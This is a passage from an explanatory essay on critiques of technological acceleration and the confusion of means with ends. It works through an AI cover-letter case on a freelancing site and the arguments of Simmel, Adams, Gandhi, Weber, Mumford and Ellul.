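# Critiques of technological acceleration that question its purpose and direction

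## What the critics claim

Critics of technological acceleration argue that a society can get faster and more efficient at nearly everything while losing track of why it wanted the results. The sociologists Georg Simmel, Max Weber and Hartmut Rosa, the historian Lewis Mumford and the French social theorist Jacques Ellul have all made versions of this argument, and writers now apply it to the race to build advanced AI. These critics disagree about a good deal, and their critique includes several claims that need different evidence. An ordinary case helps to distinguish these claims.

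### A faster job application

In April 2023 Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short contracts and freelancers bid for them, added a button that writes a ready-to-send cover letter tailored to the job description (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025, *Signaling in the Age of AI*). Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used the site's records of about 61,000 coding jobs to compare the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The average time between opening a job post and sending an application fell from 1.47 minutes to 1.08, and applications per job rose from 29 to 63. The share of posts that ended in a hire fell by 3%.

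These are before-and-after figures, and the change can't all be attributed to AI. The mix of applicants also changed, with freelancers who had never won a job on the site sending 13 percent of applications in the earlier period and 21 percent in the later one. But the pattern extends beyond this website. Walker (2026), in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*, reports that recruiters now handle roughly 291 applications per hire, against about 100 in early 2021, and that an opening takes almost 25 percent longer to fill than before the pandemic. Walker adds that about half of hiring managers say AI has improved the quality of their candidates. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which AI improved cover letters but did not increase invitations to interview. Warnock (2026), who heads a staffing firm, describes in *AI didn’t fix hiring. It built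 a bigger black hole* how a candidate uses AI to answer a job posting that AI wrote, and software then screens the answer.

Hardly anyone in this story wanted more applications. Freelancers wanted work, and employers wanted somebody who could do the job. An application is a means, which people want for what it brings about, rather than an end, which they want for its own sake. Paid work is also a means to other things, but it is closer to an end than a cover letter is. Speed is how much happens per unit of time, and in this story the means, applications, sped up.

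### Efficient at what?

Efficiency is the amount of a chosen result that someone gets per unit of time, money or effort, so it depends on which result they choose. Penn State's *Technology as a part of anthropogenic environment*, a page of course notes, gives the example of an incandescent light bulb, which turns about 2.2 percent of its electricity into light and the other 97.8 percent into heat. The same bulb is 2.2 percent efficient at lighting a dining room and 97.8 percent efficient at warming eggs in an incubator. The economist Paul Heyne argues in *Efficiency* that because the physical output of any process always equals the input, an engineer who ranks two machines must be counting only the useful output, and "useful," he writes, "is an evaluative term."

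The same holds for the freelancers. They became about 36 percent more efficient in applications per hour but about 39 percent less efficient in hires per hour of applicants' time, because twice as many people were each spending a little less time on the same number of jobs. Both figures follow from Galdin and Silbert's averages and are rough, since the site recorded usable times for only seven applications in ten. Better data would not settle which figure is the real efficiency, because that requires a judgment about what the hours were for.

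Efficiency means getting a chosen benefit at the lowest cost, whatever that benefit is. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg thinks that in practice the benefit gets chosen by default. In *What could possibly be wrong with “efficiency”?* (2017), he says that when people are told a restaurant is efficient, most think of quick service and few think of the food.

Economists have a good reply to these critiques: no committee needs to choose society's ends, because people settle them through prices. Heyne tells how a small group of people who valued hawks bought a Pennsylvania mountain in the 1930s and turned a shooting ground into a sanctuary, at a time when the public regarded hawks as vermin. They could do this by outbidding the hunters, without first winning an argument about ends. Heyne also says that this reply fails for things that carry no price, such as city streets and city air. Drivers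 use them as if they were free, and together they produce a result that no one wants. A recruiter's attention looks much like a city street in this respect, because an applicant who sends one more letter pays almost nothing for the minutes someone else spends reading it.

The direction of technology, as distinct from its speed, is which technologies people develop and for what uses. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, took nearly the opposite approach to the one-click letter by letting job seekers mark one opening a month as their first choice. Royle (2026), in *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so*, reports chief executive Daniel Chait's claim that candidates who do this are hired at about five times the rate of everyone else. Chait is selling the product, and people presumably mark the jobs that suit them best, so the figure is weak evidence that the feature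 itself improves their chances. Still, the two companies built different things while speeding up, or trying to fix, the same market.

### Reasoning about means, and acting for its own sake

Instrumental rationality is reasoning about the best means to a given end, without judging the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. Pressing the button is a faultless choice of means. Philosophers disagree about whether he *ought* to press it. He ought to if reasons for action come from what a person most wants, but presumably not if they come from what is actually worth wanting.

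That split gives the critics a modest argument and an ambitious one. The same encyclopedia entry describes a smoker who wants health more than anything but lights up out of habit. Lighting the cigarette fits the intention to smoke but not what the smoker cares about most. Critics who think hurried societies are like the smoker can make their case from people's own ends, without a theory of the good life. If they think these societies are like the madman, they have to defend a view about which ends are worth having, and readers who doubt that reason can judge ends won't accept that argument.

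The counterpart of instrumental action is action that people value for its own sake. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that bridle-making serves riding and riding serves strategy, but that the chain has to stop at something we want for itself, or else "our desire would be empty." That something may be an activity rather than a product. In MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, the philosopher Kieran Setiya calls activities with no built-in endpoint "atelic," from the Greek word for goal, and gives walking, parenting and time with friends as examples. Seeing friends is never completed, so it has no output by which to measure efficiency.

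Most work serves more than one purpose. In *Efficiency Isn't the Point*, Katie Leonard (2026), a middle-school teacher, gives the example of marking essays. A teacher who has an AI mark them saves an evening but learns less about the thirteen-year-olds who wrote them. Leonard argues that saving time is good only when it protects something that matters. Someone could accept that and still think Leonard is wrong about marking, if its purpose is to produce grades and getting to know the students is a by-product. They would then be disagreeing about what marking is for, which is the kind of question Leonard wants people to debate.

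### Four claims and what would test them

The displacement claim is that people come to pursue means such as speed and efficiency as if they were ends. In *Technological Paradigm in Ancient Taoism*, Teschner and Tomasi (2009) find this claim in Ellul, the philosopher Martin Heidegger and the political theorist Langdon Winner. They say these thinkers criticize a notion of efficiency "that subordinates to itself all non-instrumental values." Hannah Arendt thought that a society which does everything for the sake of usefulness in general can no longer say what usefulness is for. In a passage Sylvan quotes in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, she wrote that "utility established as meaning generates meaninglessness."

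Watching people hurry can't confirm this claim, because hurrying may serve their ends very well. Testing it requires a situation in which the means no longer serves the end and the people involved can see that. The claim is true of them if they keep maximizing the means anyway, and false if they stop. Experiments suit this best, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows what the means is worth. For companies and governments, the nearest substitute is to check documents and staff interviews for cases where a stated end led them to turn down a faster option. But people may also pursue a means because it is useful for almost anything. A person who saves money with no purchase in mind isn't confused, and a state that wants more computing power before it knows all the uses may not be either.

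The no-time-saved claim is that new demands take up the time that faster tools save. A tool that halves the time per task saves no time overall if people then do twice as many tasks. On Freelancer.com, the time per application fell by about a quarter, but the average freelancer sent more applications, about 13 in the 20 months after ChatGPT's release compared with 10 in the 23 months before. The time each person spent applying per month hardly changed.

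Time-use records, in which people log what they do through the day, are the natural way to test the claim that new tasks absorb the time a tool saves. If the claim is true, total hours of work and chores should hold steady after the tool arrives, rather than drop and leave more free time. It can also be partly true, if new demands take up half the saved time, for example. A comparison with similar people who never got the tool makes the result much stronger. The records can't show whether people welcomed the extra tasks. Someone who washes clothes more often because they like clean clothes has used the saved time, not lost it. Not all critics rely on this claim. Leonard grants that dishwashers and washing machines freed up hours every week, and asks what the hours are for.

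Chait, the Greenhouse executive, gives a small-scale example of the lost-control claim, which says that competition and momentum leave nobody able to choose the direction of technology. Chait told Royle that each side of the job market uses AI to solve its own problem, and together they make the system worse. Candidates whom employers overlook send more applications, and employers who can't read them all buy more filters. Applicants know what an application is for but send a hundred because everyone else does, so this is not a case of mistaking a means for an end.

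The claim is true only if the people involved want a different course and cannot get it, even by acting together. In its strong form, that *nobody* can choose, one clear case of people stopping or redirecting a technology under competitive pressure would refute it. A weaker form, that competition makes choosing much harder, survives such a case and has to be tested by counting successes and failures. Historical cases can test both forms. Formal models can show that a trap is possible and under what conditions, but not that anyone is in one. It is also always useful to check whether someone does have control. Users of Freelancer.com may be stuck, for example, but the company could change the rules that ration their applications at any time. It allows free members 6 bids and those who pay $8.95 a month up to 100, and Cui, Dias and Ye found the one-click letter offered at that paid tier.

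The last claim, about deliberation, is that technology changes faster than people and institutions can decide what they want from it. This is easy to confuse with lost control, which is when a town wants a new road moved and can't get it moved. The deliberation claim concerns cases where the road opens while the town is still holding hearings. The claim is true if decisions regularly come after a practice has become hard to change, and if more time would have changed those decisions. The second condition tends to be forgotten. If people given an extra year would have decided the same thing, or would have used the year to put off thinking, the speed did no harm of this kind. Dated histories of inventions and the laws that followed them help test the first condition. Experiments on hurried decisions help test the second, but only for individuals and small groups, not for institutions such as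 parliaments.

Some of the four claims could be true and others false, and they call for different remedies. Slowing down would directly address only the deliberation claim. People who mistake a means for an end will still do so at a slower pace, and competitors who can't coordinate now still won't be able to after a year's delay unless someone uses that time to bring them together.

### Danger, fairness and technology itself

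Even if a button that writes job application letters were perfectly safe and free to every job seeker, it would still produce letters that no one wants to read. This report covers that complaint, which is separate from three others that often accompany it.

Some critics argue that fast technology is dangerous. They usually take the path as given and ask how to weigh its benefits against its hazards. In *Which Way?*, Stirling, O'Donovan and Ayre (2018) argue that good governance must also consider which direction progress takes and which direction gets the incentives. The two arguments overlap, since danger is one good reason to reject a direction. But the risk of a path doesn't by itself determine whether it is worth taking, since even a safe one can be pointless.

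Another complaint is that the gains go to the wrong people. Distributing the gains from a technology is different from choosing which technology to pursue, and Stirling (2009), in *Direction, Distribution and Diversity!*, objects to policies that try to reduce the inequities of a path that favors the powerful when they could back a path that helps the poor. Who gets to choose the technology is also a question of fairness. Heyne says that economic efficiency counts only the valuations of people willing and able to pay.

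Critics of technology's direction need not think technology is bad in itself, though some writers do. A critic of one technology often wants another one built, and may want it built quickly. Stirling complains that politicians treat any dissent over direction as "anti-technology," and that debate is reduced to "how fast?" and "who leads?", leaving out "which way?" and "why?"

### Terms from the AI debate

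A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, able to write, program, reason and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of these models. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. The AI race is the competition among companies or states to build and deploy the most capable AI systems first. Capability is a means in the sense used above, and an unusually flexible one. The critics' question about ends therefore applies to it, as does the reply that some means are worth having before anyone has decided how to use them.

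## The first arguments, from Simmel to Mumford

The modern argument about means and ends begins with Georg Simmel's *The Philosophy of Money* (1978), first published in German in 1900. Simmel set out to explain why people come to want money for its own sake. Between 1904 and 1934, the American historian Henry Adams, Mohandas Gandhi, Max Weber and Lewis Mumford took up related questions, though they weren't a school and made different claims.

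### Simmel's chain of means

Simmel says that having a purpose involves needing some way to reach it. A god whose wishes came true at once would have no purposes, because nothing would stand between the wish and the result. People have to go through steps. Someone who wants D finds that C produces D, B produces C and A produces B, and so starts with A. The more people know about causes, the longer the chains they can build, and with long chains they can achieve things that they couldn't with short ones.

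Simmel's next premise is that people have limited attention and can take only the current step now. He concludes that they serve the end best when they "treat the means as if it were the end itself." Keeping the whole chain of steps in mind would take effort away from the current one. It would also be discouraging, since most steps are trivial on their own.

Value also spreads along the chain from ends to means, much as readers admire a great poet's weak poems because of the strong ones. Strictly speaking, a means has this value only because of its end, and loses it as soon as somebody finds an easier way to reach that end. But Simmel thinks that as chains lengthen, people's interest more and more often stops at a means before reaching the end. Competition and the division of labor lengthen the chains further, and everyone is born into customs whose original purpose hardly anyone still asks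 about.

Simmel's main example is money, which is useful only for getting other things. He argues that how far people treat it as an end depends on their economy. The ancient Greeks mostly used money to buy things to consume, so the end was always close. In an industrial economy, money mostly goes into production, which is several steps further from anything people enjoy. Simmel also claims, without giving figures, that greed for money was strongest when religion stopped giving people a final purpose, as in the decline of Greece and Rome and in his own day.

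Simmel then applies the argument to technology. Electric light is far better than an oil lamp, he writes, but "the essential thing is not the lighting itself but what becomes more fully visible." People thrilled by the telegraph and telephone forget to ask whether the message was worth sending, and he says the speed of communication gained its high standing by "usurpation." Henry David Thoreau had made the same complaint in *Walden* (1854), where he called modern inventions "improved means to an unimproved end" and doubted that Maine and Texas had anything important to telegraph each other. For Simmel, the mistake is to take progress within a field as proof that the field matters, which is nearly the full displacement claim.

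### Adams and the coal curve

Henry Adams's *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, is about speed, whereas Simmel's argument doesn't depend on how fast his chains get longer. Adams chose coal as his measure of social movement, reasoning that people in the nineteenth century already measured their progress by it. He estimated that the useful power the world got from coal doubled every ten years from 1840 to 1900, a 64-fold increase. Part of the increase came from better engines. By 1900 people got three to four times as much power from each ton as in 1840, so the tonnage must have grown only 16 to 21 times.

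Adams also took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905 and halved it for each decade before that, which gave 234 horsepower for 1835. This is a weak check on the coal figures, because the 234 comes from the rule itself and Adams did not compare it with any actual ship. He had even less evidence for earlier centuries. He suggested a doubling time of twenty-five or fifty years for the eighteenth century and said the choice hardly mattered. He expected every American alive in 2000 to know how to control unlimited power, and he thought the human mind "would need to jump" to keep up.

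The extrapolation was badly wrong about power. Doubling every ten years means a thousandfold increase per century, which would give a liner about 31 million horsepower in 2005. The *Queen Mary 2*, which entered service in 2004, has about 157,000. World energy use did grow roughly tenfold over the twentieth century, but engines can't have improved enough to make up the remaining factor of a hundred. Adams had sixty years of data on one fuel. He did consider that growth might level off, remarking that if the mind behaved like a vegetable, it would reach its limits.

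Adams's two claims about people could still be true. He makes the strongest form of the lost-control claim, that humanity could not stop for a single instant and that resistance is "futile and fatal." He also makes a version of the deliberation claim, that the average mind had fallen behind by 1850. But he describes no one who tried to stop a technology and failed, or who needed more time to decide about one. The coal curve shows that power grew, but power may grow quickly because people keep choosing to use it.

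### Gandhi on the railways

In 1909, the year the Italian poet Filippo Marinetti launched Futurism in praise of speed, Gandhi, then a lawyer in South Africa, wrote a short book against modern civilization. *Hind Swaraj* (1910) is a dialogue between a skeptical Reader and an Editor who gives Gandhi's own views. In the chapter on railways, *The Condition of India (Continued)*, the Editor says that trains let the English hold India, spread plague and made famines more frequent, because people sold their grain to whichever market paid most. These are claims about consequences, and evidence could settle them. A railway that takes grain out of a district can also bring it in, and the Editor allows that the link to famine is debatable.

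He also argues that a machine that adds speed helps people who do harm and is of little use to anyone else. Doing good, he says, takes a long time, and the people who do it aren't in a hurry: "Good travels at a snail's pace." Harm is quick, since it takes time to build a house and none to destroy it. The Reader objects that good men can take the train too, and the Editor replies by restating the premise. The premise is too strong, since a doctor taking medicine to an outbreak is doing good and is in a hurry.

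Gandhi's example of pilgrimage works better. When holy places were hard to reach, mostly real devotees made the journey, and the train let swindlers come as well. A one-click cover letter removes a similar test of commitment, because people with little interest in a job used to have to write the letter themselves. The old test wasn't necessarily a good one, since a long journey on foot also kept out devotees who were old or ill.

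Gandhi argues that fast transport serves some purposes better than others, so people who choose a speed are partly choosing a direction. This argument doesn't quite fit any of the four claims, and he doesn't say that travelers have forgotten why they travel. When the Reader credits the railways with creating Indian national feeling, the Editor answers that India's leading men had long crossed the country on foot or by bullock cart and learned one another's languages on the way, so in his view slow travel had served national feeling better.

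### Weber on what science can't answer

Gandhi was sure which ends were good, but Weber, in his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*, denied that any scholar could prove which ends are good. He starts from the fact that science never finishes. Every result raises new questions, and scientists expect their work to be out of date in ten, twenty or fifty years. Weber asks why anyone would give their life to work that can't be finished.

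Practical people value science for its useful results, but usefulness depends on a purpose that science doesn't supply. Medicine takes for granted that doctors should preserve life and reduce suffering. A doctor can learn from it how to keep a dying patient alive, but not whether to do so when the patient begs to die. In general, Weber says, people can learn from natural science what they must do if they wish to master life technically, but it leaves open whether they should wish to.

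More science can't close this gap, because ultimate values conflict and no experiment can rank them. Turning the other cheek is dignified by the standard of the Sermon on the Mount, but undignified to someone who thinks people have a duty to resist evil. Each person has to decide which of these "warring gods" to serve. People can still use science to clarify the decision by finding out which means an end requires, what side effects those means will have and whether the end is consistent with their deeper commitments.

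Weber makes the logical point that no amount of knowledge about means can determine a choice of ends. The displacement claim, that people have mistaken means for ends, is a different one, but it needs this premise, because if better means automatically brought better ends, there would be little to worry about. The premise also means that the critics can't claim scientific authority for telling people that their ends are wrong.

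Weber also reports a bleaker argument from Leo Tolstoy. A peasant of the past could die having had his fill of life, but a person who lives amid endless progress always dies partway through. So death has no meaning for civilized people, and neither does their life. The argument works only if a life must be completable to have meaning. The atelic activities that Kieran Setiya describes, such as time with friends, have no endpoint, and people don't find them meaningless. Weber doesn't adopt Tolstoy's conclusion, and says he affirms the value of science by doing his own work.

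### Mumford's clock

Mumford (1934), in *Technics and Civilization*, combined most of these themes in a history of machines that begins in the medieval monastery. Benedictine monks lived by fixed hours and needed bells to mark them. Mechanical clocks appeared by the thirteenth century, when people in towns also wanted an orderly routine, and dividing the hour into sixty minutes became common around 1345. Mumford calls the clock, rather than the steam engine, "the key-machine of the modern industrial age."

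His reason is that a clock produces only seconds and minutes, which are the same whatever happens in them. A shepherd who counts from the day the ewes lambed measures time by events and has nothing to save, whereas someone who counts in minutes can add them up, run short of them and save them. People had to think of time as a quantity before they could want to be fast in general, rather than just want a particular thing soon. In Mumford's account, the habit then extended to bodily needs, and people ate by the clock rather than when they felt hungry.

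A reviewer in the Virginia Quarterly Review disputed this history, arguing that people had worked on measuring time for a thousand years before the monastery clocks, and that the church had needed astronomy to fix the date of Easter. Swer (2004), in *Technics and (para)praxis*, argues that Freud's theories underlie Mumford's views of mind, culture and history. The point about minutes holds despite both objections, since it doesn't matter much who counted them first. The monks fit the displacement claim poorly, though, because they kept strict time for an end they never forgot. Mumford also thinks society would soon collapse without the coordination that clocks allow.

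### The stone and the 736 pounds

Mumford calls the modern outcome "purposeless materialism" and, in *The future of Technics and Civilisation*, explains how it develops. Profit and power come from using machines, so people treat activities that need little equipment as negligible. They produce goods whether or not anyone needs them and apply power whether or not it is effective. Owning things becomes a sign of ability and foresight, and lacking them a sign of failure. Eventually people justify consumption by saying that it keeps the machines running, and "the means are presently converted into an end."

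His main illustration comes from the English mathematician Charles Babbage, who reported a French experiment with a 1,080-pound block of stone. The experimenter measured how much force each way of moving it required.

| How the stone moved | Force needed (pounds) |
|---|---|
| Dragged over the quarry floor | 758 |
| Dragged over planks | 652 |
| On a wooden platform, over planks | 606 |
| The same, with the wood soaped | 182 |
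| On three-inch rollers, over the quarry floor | 34 |
| On the rollers, over a wooden floor | 22 |

Dragging the stone over the quarry floor takes about 34 times as much force as rolling it over wood, and so about 34 times as much energy over the same distance. Careful preparation would make 736 of the 758 pounds of force, or 97 percent, unnecessary. Mumford thinks many supposed gains in efficiency involve this kind of waste, and that modern people feel superior because they have "736 pounds to waste."

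That number is a little too simple, because it leaves out the work of cutting the rollers and laying the floor. Rollers on the bare quarry floor reduce the force to 34 pounds, so the wooden floor saves only 12 more and may not be worth laying for a single stone. If coal is cheap and carpenters are scarce, dragging could be the cheaper method. How much of the 736 pounds is waste depends on what people are trying to save, which Mumford assumes is power.

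The example also does not, on its own, support the claim about displacement. Everyone in it wants the stone moved, and an engineer could fix the waste without thinking about ends. It becomes relevant only when people begin to count the power itself as the achievement. Mumford accuses some technologists of this when he says that they confuse the energy spent with the work done. Adams's curve can lead to the same confusion, because if power is the measure of progress, a quarry that drags its stones is 34 times as advanced as one that rolls them.

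Mumford's verdict is milder than his examples. He thinks modern civilization has probably brought a "net gain," but a smaller one than people imagine when they look at only one side of the balance sheet. Much machinery, he says, is useful as a crutch is while a leg heals, and it is a mistake to think a society where everyone has crutches is more efficient than one where most people walk. He doesn't calculate the gains and losses himself, so his estimate of the net gain is an impression.

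Mumford relies mostly on other writers for his claim that faster transport and communication save no time. The economist Thorstein Veblen had wondered whether the typewriter, the telephone and the car had wasted more effort than they saved, because they multiplied letters, calls and journeys out of all proportion to real need. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had noted that each improvement in transport increased the area over which people had to move. The economist John Maynard Keynes, by contrast, had recently predicted that machines would leave people free to enjoy their ends. Mumford adds that before 1850 travel and communication were so difficult that people heard from far away only when the matter was urgent. Once communication became easy, trivial messages interrupted them as readily as important ones. This is the pilgrimage argument applied to mail. Mumford gives no figures, and Veblen's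 version rests heavily on the words "real need," because if people wanted the extra calls, they got something for their time.

### Choice and drift

Adams thought that humanity was in the grip of forces it could not resist, but Mumford thought that people had set the course themselves. "The machine itself," he wrote, "makes no demands and holds out no promises." He argued that people's wishes changed first, in the monastery, the army and the counting-house, and that people "had become mechanical before they perfected complicated machines." *Choice and the Machine* (2014) reproduces a passage from his introduction in which he says that choice works through small everyday decisions as well as dramatic struggles, and that people who see no choice in the growth of technology have failed to notice the effects until they piled up.

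This rejects the strong form of the lost-control claim. But small choices can add up to a result that nobody chose, as with the drivers on Heyne's city streets. Mumford partly concedes this when he writes of the "unconscious drift of technic and economic forces," which he hoped better social institutions would control. He makes a good case that human decisions produce the direction of technology. Showing that people can choose that direction together requires a further argument, and his history contains more examples of drift than of such choices.

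Mumford was not against machines. He approved of canning when it carried a harvest through the year or to a place that couldn't grow the food, but disapproved of canned goods in country districts where fresh fruit was available. He complained that people in his own time used new technology, such as electricity, for the purposes of the coal age.

His later books are darker. *The Myth of the Machine*, in two volumes (1967 and 1970), is about what he called megamachines. *Lewis Mumford & the Humanized Habitat* (Kearley, 1990) describes these as great labor forces, modeled on armies, in which ancient rulers took people from their families and communities and made them replaceable parts. In the second volume, *The Pentagon of Power* (1970), Mumford disputes the idea that toolmaking made us human. He points out that gorillas build nests, while five-year-olds who can talk and reason handle tools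 poorly. If he is right, better tools are a bad measure of human development. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found the book's analysis familiar by then. Mumford was now calling on people to withdraw from the "pentagon of power," as *Bereft of Reason* recounts, which is a much smaller choice than redirecting a whole civilization.

### From attending to means to losing ends

Simmel and Mumford both see people absorbed in means and infer that they have lost their ends. Adams and Gandhi make a looser version of this inference when they take the speed of modern life as a sign that something has gone wrong with its purpose. Simmel's own argument shows why the inference is weak. If concentrating on the means is the best way to reach the end, then people who have forgotten the purpose of their work look just like people who are serving it well. For example, a surgeon can think only about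 the next stitch without having forgotten the patient.

Simmel gives militarism as an example of a means drowning out its end, since states build up huge armies and do everything they can to avoid using them. But he also mentions that people praise large armies for preventing war, and if that is their purpose, an unused army is serving it. If the buildup then helped to bring on the war of 1914, the armies failed at their purpose, which is a different fault from having none.

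A means can also become an end without any loss. Someone who takes up running for their health may come to love it, and then has two reasons to run. To show a loss, a critic has to find people who pursue a means that no longer serves them. Simmel remarks that a means ought to lose its value once an easier one is available, which suggests where to look. Mumford comes closest to such a case with the canned goods in fruit-growing districts, but people there may have bought the cans because they were cheap or saved time in the kitchen.

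Simmel also argues that every goal, once people reach it, turns out to be a stage on the way to something else, so that in the last analysis "ends are only means." If so, there was never a final end to lose. The critics' argument still holds, because it only requires people to care more about some stages than others. For example, someone who wants lamps in order to read has good reason to complain if the money for lamps comes out of the money for books.

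A society may also lose sight of its ends because of what it measures, even when no individual is confused about them. Suppose a country measures its progress by the coal it burns. Every quarry owner may know what the stone is for, but the national figure will still rise when they drag it and fall when they buy rollers, which let them move it with less coal. This version of the displacement claim is easier to test than Simmel's because it doesn't require guessing what people have forgotten. A researcher only needs to find out which figure the people in charge reward, and whether they keep rewarding it once they know it no longer tracks the result they wanted.

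## Efficiency as the ruling standard

Mumford admired the printing press but disliked the newspapers it produced, and he hoped people could keep the machine and improve the papers. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that this was impossible. People who spend their days keeping up with machines, he thought, need newspapers that flatter them and help them release tension. An intellectually serious newspaper would either go unread or eventually turn its readers against industrial life. On this view, bad newspapers help hold the society together, so people can't simply drop them like a habit.

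Simmel and Mumford had written about people who become absorbed in means rather than ends. Between the 1940s and the 1970s, several European thinkers described whole societies in which efficiency is the standard for nearly every decision, whatever individuals think about it. Ellul, who taught law at Bordeaux, developed this idea in the most detail.

### The one best means

Ellul uses the word "technique" for all methods that people choose for their efficiency, in machinery and every other field. People have always had methods. Someone picking fruit climbs the tree, leaves the unripe fruit and tries not to waste effort. But Ellul says people now compare methods deliberately, calculate the results and keep only the best. A traditional swordsmith made blades in the shape he had learned, whereas a modern analyst can work out which shape cuts best. Ellul calls the outcome a "quest of the one best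 means in every field," and his examples include shaving, the Normandy landings and the cremation of deportees.

In *Technique and Control*, Elwell (2026) connects this to what Weber called rationalization, in which goal-directed calculation increasingly replaces custom, feeling and moral conviction as a reason for acting. Ellul dates the change to the eighteenth century. Before then, efficiency was one reason among several for adopting a method, and people could refuse it. He says the classical Greeks deliberately kept their techniques modest because they valued balance and self-control. His theory therefore implies that people have lost a choice they once had.

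### From catching criminals to watching everyone

The police are one of Ellul's main examples. By the early 1950s, the French criminal police had installed a punched-card index that allowed 400 combinations, so investigators could start from the hour of a crime, the weapon or the objects stolen. The index was meant to help police catch criminals more effectively, which hardly anyone opposes.

The choice of method then becomes automatic. Ellul compares it to choosing between 3 and 4, because once people have measured two methods, the person who appears to choose is only recording which one is better. A detective who preferred to rely on memory would solve fewer cases than a colleague with the index. Ellul adds that people who use other means lose to people who use technical ones. He thinks, for example, that only propaganda can answer propaganda.

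Techniques also multiply, which Ellul calls self-augmentation. His first law is that technical progress is irreversible within a civilization. His second is that it tends to grow geometrically, because techniques combine with one another. Ten methods can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so the possible combinations grow faster than the methods. But he doesn't estimate how many of these combinations are useful, so the second law is a guess about the rate. Techniques also create problems that require more technique. Kitchen garbage-disposal units pollute rivers, for example, and engineers then have to find ways to restore oxygen to the water. The police files grew in a similar way. Paris police kept "suspect files" on anyone they had ever suspected, for any reason, even with no legal case against them. Ellul thought the files could cover half of all adult men, and that officers would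 want to keep adding to them.

Techniques in different fields then come to depend on each other. Ellul's history begins with the flying shuttle of 1733, which let weavers use more yarn than spinners could make. The spinning jenny then produced more yarn than weavers could use, and Edmund Cartwright built a power loom to use it. Factories full of machines needed banks to finance them and railways to carry the goods. Workers crowded into cities, which then needed planning and mass entertainment. Governments had to coordinate all this and needed propaganda and education to make people cooperate willingly. Surveillance likewise works better if the police have close ties with schools and trade unions, and films and newspapers teach the public to accept it.

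In Ellul's account, the police begin with the purpose of catching criminals, but that purpose changes. To be sure of catching every criminal, they must watch everyone, and preventing crimes is better still. Their goal becomes order in general, and whether an action is legal matters less than whether it works. Ellul insists that no government has to plan this. He concludes that when a human goal conflicts with the way a technique works, people usually adjust the goal. For society as a whole, he says, it is as though "ends disappear, as a result of the magnitude of the very means."

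Ellul supports this with predictions about the year 2000 that a French weekly collected from eminent scientists in 1960. The scientists promised health, comfort and abundance, presumably for the sake of happiness. One specialist also expected to control emotions directly through the nervous system. Ellul asks why people should be promised comfort if they could be made to feel happy without it.

### What were the police efficient at?

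The police argument depends on the words "to be sure," which make the goal catching every criminal. Watching everyone may well be the most efficient way to do that, but it is a very poor way to catch most criminals while leaving other people alone.

Ellul nearly concedes that efficiency depends on a chosen end. He mentions manufacturers who gave up high output per worker to get steadier output, and says they made no real choice because they had only found the old method less efficient "from another point of view." But that other point of view is a different end. A method has no efficiency until someone chooses the result, just as a light bulb's efficiency depends on whether it is meant to light a room or warm eggs. A society that ranks its methods by efficiency must therefore still have ends. Ellul himself calls efficiency the "fixed end" of technique, though he also says that technique pursues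 no end at all.

The narrower claim about measurement still holds. As in the example of the country that counts its coal, people can overlook what is harder to count. A police chief can count arrests more easily than measure the value to citizens of not being watched, and may leave that value out of the calculation.

Societies also reject efficient methods. In 1961 the US Supreme Court barred state courts from convicting people with evidence that police had seized illegally, even though this meant some guilty people would go free. Ellul himself reported that companies bought patents on better machines in order not to use them, and that in 1933 buyers acquired machines already running at England's largest glass factory and destroyed them. He expected owners to suffer for this resistance, and wrote that capitalism "will be crushed by this automatism." Capitalism outlived the Soviet Union, whose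 supporters boasted that it adopted every technical advance. Ellul gave no date, so his prediction could still come true, but the evidence so far is against it.

Most of the theory is harder to test than that. If people abandon a harmful technique, Ellul counts whatever replaces it as further technical progress. If a government intervenes for moral reasons, he says the effect will be negative or nil, and if the intervention works, he calls it political technique. By these rules the Supreme Court's decision isn't evidence against his theory, so a decision in favor of the police wouldn't have been evidence for it. *Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, describes an early conference on Ellul's ideas where Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, suggested that the concept of technique was too broad.

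A later essay in The New Atlantis, sympathetic to Ellul, grants that his claim that nothing escapes technique is not literally true. In its account of the American food system during the 2020 lockdowns, a farmer who supplied liquid eggs to school cafeterias had neither the equipment nor the contracts to sell to shops, so he had to kill thousands of hens while supermarkets were short of eggs. Some small farmers outside that system did well. Large producers had become very efficient at supplying cafeterias in normal times, but that did not make them efficient at feeding people.

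### The charge of determinism

Scholars often accuse Ellul of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. Elwell calls the charge standard, but he thinks Ellul's theory has held up well and expects artificial intelligence to give large organizations still more control. Ellul denied the charge in his foreword to the 1964 American edition of *The Technological Society*. He wrote that he was describing the most probable course of events and that three things could prove him wrong: a general war, an act of God, or enough people seeing the threat and asserting their freedom. He also urged each reader to resist in daily life.

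The foreword's appeal to readers is hard to reconcile with the main text, which says that the human being is no longer "in any sense the agent of choice." If this were literally true, the appeal would be pointless. The foreword gives the better theory, which describes a strong tendency that people can resist. Ellul also held later, in *The Technological System*, that the system is not closed. But he never says how strong this tendency is or what weakens it.

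Ellul's style makes the problem worse. He writes that technique "demands" and "tolerates" things, which is why the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong complained that he "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster." Only people can demand things, so readers have to restate each such sentence in terms of who wants what and what happens to them if they refuse. Some of Ellul's claims hold up very well when restated this way. For example, an army that refuses a better weapon may lose to one that accepts it. This is the lost-control claim, and it applies where people have rivals and the technique helps them compete.

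Competition explains the police example less well, because a city's police force has no competitor that will take over its work if it declines to keep files on innocent people. Ellul's explanation here is that citizens want order so much that even those who dislike the police approve of each improvement. But if so, the files grow because people want order. They may want it too much, or without considering what they give up for it, but that is a criticism of their ends rather than proof that they no longer have any.

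### Reason as calculation

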